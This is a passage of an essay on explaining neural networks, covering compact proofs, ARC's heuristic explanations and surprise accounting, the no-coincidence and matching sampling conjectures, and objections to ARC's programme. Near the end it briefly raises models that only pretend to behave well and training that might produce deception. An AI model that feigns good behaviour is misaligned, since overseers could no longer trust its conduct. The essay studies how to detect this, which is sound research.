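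Networks that fit the description better also get better guarantees. Some of the proofs treat attention as if it depended on size alone. Among the 151 networks, those for which this is closer to the truth tend to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. The link is only moderate. For the type of proof where it is clearest, it accounts for about 41% of the variation. Still, it provides a way to grade an explanation without relying on whether people find it satisfying. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, whatever method produced them, because the guarantee measures an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity.

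Gross and colleagues admit that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks, and that they couldn't do much to shorten the part about copying. Their networks have 8,320 *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while the largest language models have many billions. Complete understanding is rare even at much smaller sizes. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that Hilton's team believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The team failed to do the same for the next largest it seriously studied, which has 432.

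### Why proofs may be too strict

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that funded the work on compact proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* welcomes the finding that shorter proofs explain more, but doubts that anyone will ever prove guarantees about the behaviour of large networks.

It is hard to prove a tight bound on the errors. Suppose a calculation adds up 100 small errors, each +1 or −1. If they are unrelated, the total will typically be around 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several of the network's tables separately. Each simplification did little harm, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

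Proving that errors don't line up means proving an absence of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although mathematicians expect it because there is no sign of anything that would favour one digit over another.

ARC proposes to accept *heuristic explanations*. A heuristic explanation assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. If someone later points out more structure, the guess changes. Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later curve detector, they conclude that the first helps drive the second. A proof would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal, but the researchers assume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

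ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of a network that finds the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates of the network's accuracy are much closer to the true value than the proofs' bounds are, but they are not guaranteed to hold.

### Counting surprise

If an explanation need not be a proof, we need another way to judge it. ARC suggests asking how surprising the explanandum still is once we have the explanation. Surprise is measurable in *bits*: an event with probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth 1. We then add the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning the number of things in it that just happened to work out:

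total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's upper and lower halves each take all eight inputs and combine them through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE for every possible input, even though it looks random.

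With no explanation of why the output is TRUE, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs is like a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.

*The final gate is an OR.* Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each case now takes log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

Each wire into a gate in the upper half has a partner in the lower half, and the two wires into the final gate, where the halves meet, form one more pair. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. This pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify, one for each pair.

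The paired wires next to the inputs therefore always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one of the two gates they lead to is an AND and the other an OR, the gates' outputs are opposite too. If the gates are the same kind and we don't know which, their outputs are independent. We haven't yet noticed any pattern in the gates, so they are equally likely to be the same kind or different kinds, and the correlation halves at each layer. After three layers it is −0.125. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves do, which now has probability 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.21875. So each case is TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

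The lower half has an OR gate wherever the upper half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Noticing this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the lower half computes the opposite of the upper half. One of them is therefore always TRUE, which completes the explanation.

| What we have noticed | Cost of stating it | Cost of what remains | Total |
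|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last of the three explanations is a proof, but all three are measured on the same scale. Dowek had several measures of an explanation but no way to weigh one against another. On that scale, a long law that explains everything can be compared directly with a short one that leaves some things to chance.

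The scale also shows when a general explanation is worthwhile. A circuit of the same design with sixteen inputs has 65,536 cases, but stating the whole pattern would take only 47 bits. We can apply roughly the same method to the calculator numbers. The chance that a random number is a multiple of 37 is 1 in 37, or 5.2 bits, so the table of sixteen divisions leaves about 83 bits of surprise. The algebra replaces these with two coincidences, that 37 divides both 111,111 and 12,210, for about 10 bits. Each further number with equal steps would add 5.2 bits to the first total and nothing to the second. The remaining 10 bits fit the earlier impression that the algebra explains the sixteen numbers but not why 37 divides 111.

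Sometimes no general law would shorten the explanation of a network's behaviour. Suppose someone tosses a coin to assign a yes or no to each of 1,000 people, and a network memorises the answers. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits, and no shorter description would reproduce them. In ARC's view, the table is then a good enough explanation of the network's answers. If the answers instead followed a 10-bit rule with 20 exceptions, we could state the rule and the exceptions in about 150 bits, and the table would be a poor explanation.

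In the third row of the circuit table, the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and saves 15.08, so on its own it gains only 0.08 bits. A search that kept only clear improvements might stop there and miss the real explanation, which depends on this pattern. These bit counts also depend on assumptions, such as AND and OR being equally likely. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes surprise accounting as still informal, with many details missing.

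### Does every coincidence have a reason?

All this is useful only if there are explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle that would support the idea that there are, which is that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, we would expect someone to be able to tell us why, even without a proof. The principle allows for small coincidences, like the repeated 1828 in e that Lange discusses, since a four-digit match has a 1 in 10,000 chance and there are many places to look for one.

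ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture precise enough to be disproved. It concerns *reversible* circuits, which take strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits and always give different outputs for different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

Let n be 10. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns inputs that end in ten zeros into outputs that end in ten ones.

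ARC conjectures that there is a program that takes a circuit and a hint and decides whether to accept the circuit. The program would accept every circuit with the property when given a suitable hint, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. Its running time and the length of the suitable hints would grow no faster than some power of the circuit's size. The hint serves as the explanation, and it need not prove that the circuit has the property.

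If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP would mean that every statement of a very wide class has a short proof. ARC suspects that the 99% version is true but can't be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. ARC says it might lose faith that networks can be explained in its sense if this version turned out to be false. ARC also notes that even if it is true, some checking program might work with hints that don't correspond to anything about the circuit's structure, so the hints need not be reasons why the circuit has the property.

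### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete aim. People normally find out how often a network does something by running it on random inputs and counting. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that someone who understands the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same time. ARC is mainly interested in disasters too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this can measure each failure separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the chances to get 1 in 10¹⁸. Counting disasters directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

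ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. If the network's output has variance V, averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of V/N. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, if we give it a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation's length can grow at most in proportion to the number of parameters.

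The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply be the right answer. Dowek's definition had a similar weakness. To address the loophole, ARC fixes the explanation first and then randomly chooses which question about the network the estimator has to answer. If there are enough possible questions, a list of all the answers would be too long to serve as the explanation.

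The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, which ARC can't yet define exactly. Roughly, it may not assume that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, we expect an average output of 0 by default, and the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs we try. Sampling then gives an estimate of 1 for the average output. A mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 checked cases, which gives 100 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It can give 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the output is always 1. This requirement is much like Hempel's distinction between laws and accidents.

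In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved the aim for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random parameters. These are simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their methods start from the known distribution of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more precision, similar statistics for larger groups, without ever running the network. For networks with 256 neurons in each layer, the best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The methods did particularly well with rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000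 with a relative error under 30%, when sampling would usually have found no such event.

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to do better on deeper networks, using any method, though ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers. Refined forms of sampling did best among the published entries, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant. In one entrant's tests, a version of ARC's method was 46 times better than sampling at depth 4 but only 1.3 times better at depth 32. The highest-ranked entrants hadn't published their methods, so these results don't settle what is possible.

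ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling by at least a small, growing margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December that an unreleased OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The paper also identified several kinds of problem where the conjectured speedup does exist. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling.

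The successes with random networks show that good estimators exist, but provide hardly any evidence that trained networks have explanations of the required kind, because a random network has no learned structure and the explanation in ARC's principle can be empty for it. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation as training changes the network, which Hilton expects to be much harder. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

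### Which facts need a reason?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to doubt that the programme could succeed. One of his objections is that an explanation of a network must accept some regularities as brute facts. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training text. The deeper reasons lie in American history, and studying the network will not reveal them. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also count as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities to accept as brute facts.

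His other main objection concerns generality. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects these facts. By the usual standards, deriving both facts from the law of gravitation would explain them better. But the model doesn't use that law, so the derivation would be a worse explanation of the model. A search that rewards general laws could also spend all its time rediscovering physics and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

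ARC has since changed its position on the first objection. Its earlier overview gave the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as a possible brute fact, but ARC now holds that everything that follows from computation alone, including this value, must have an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept the consequence that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing any games. ARC now allows brute facts only about the outside world, such as how often people ask for help with homework. It is content to learn these from samples because nobody has optimised the world to deceive us, whereas training might produce a model that deceives us.

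ARC answers the objection about gravity by saying that it no longer needs to choose which facts to explain. It plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as the model acquires it, so the record would leave out any law the model never learned. This answer is reasonable in principle, and Aristotle would recognise the limit it sets, which is that an explanation should be only as general as the structure it describes. But nobody has yet built such a record for a network that has learned anything interesting.

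### Explanations that nobody can read

A model with a trillion parameters could have an explanation about a trillion numbers long. ARC accepts this length, and accepts that no person may ever understand the explanation. It is meant for an algorithm, which uses it to estimate how often the model will do harm.

In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi took a more hopeful view, arguing that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The networks that find the largest number are evidence for this view, because training produced the method "Give the largest number the most weight and copy it", and Gross and colleagues found it in the parameters. If networks contain explanations in this sense, it is a question of fact whether a given explanation is faithful, and compact proofs are one way to test it. But finding one readable method in a network doesn't show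 that all of its behaviour is readable. The failure to find a readable explanation of the network with 432 parameters is a reason for caution, though a single failure doesn't show that none exists.

The two views agree about small cases. People prefer the explanation of the circuit that ends with De Morgan's laws, and it also scores better under surprise accounting. In the work on compact proofs, the shorter proofs needed more human understanding. The views differ when the shortest explanation is still enormous. An explanation made of a trillion numbers can count as short, because the comparison is with a list of everything the network does.

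A reliable estimate that a model will cause a disaster once in 10¹⁸ uses would serve ARC's purpose even if the reasons for it were too long for anyone to read. But it would leave us where the proof of the Riemann hypothesis left mathematicians in November 2026, with good grounds for believing something but no idea why it is true. If explanations are what produce understanding, as D'Alessandro and Lehet hold, then the result ARC wants is better described as material from which someone might make an explanation.

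### Which inputs does it cover?

All these methods except the brute-force proof, which examines every input, depend on generalising beyond the inputs examined, but they don't depend on readability. The cubic proof covers more than 16 million inputs by examining far fewer cases. A heuristic explanation makes claims about unseen inputs, and later discoveries can overturn those claims. Gross and colleagues' method also generalises across networks, since they developed it on one and then applied it to all 151.

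But each result describes an average over a particular range of inputs. In the networks that find the largest number, copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. This hardly affects the accuracy, because only about 0.014% of all inputs consist entirely of such numbers. Someone who compared only small numbers could get many wrong answers from a network with a proven accuracy of 95%, even though the proof is correct. A law that explained this person's results would have to include the point above which copying becomes reliable.
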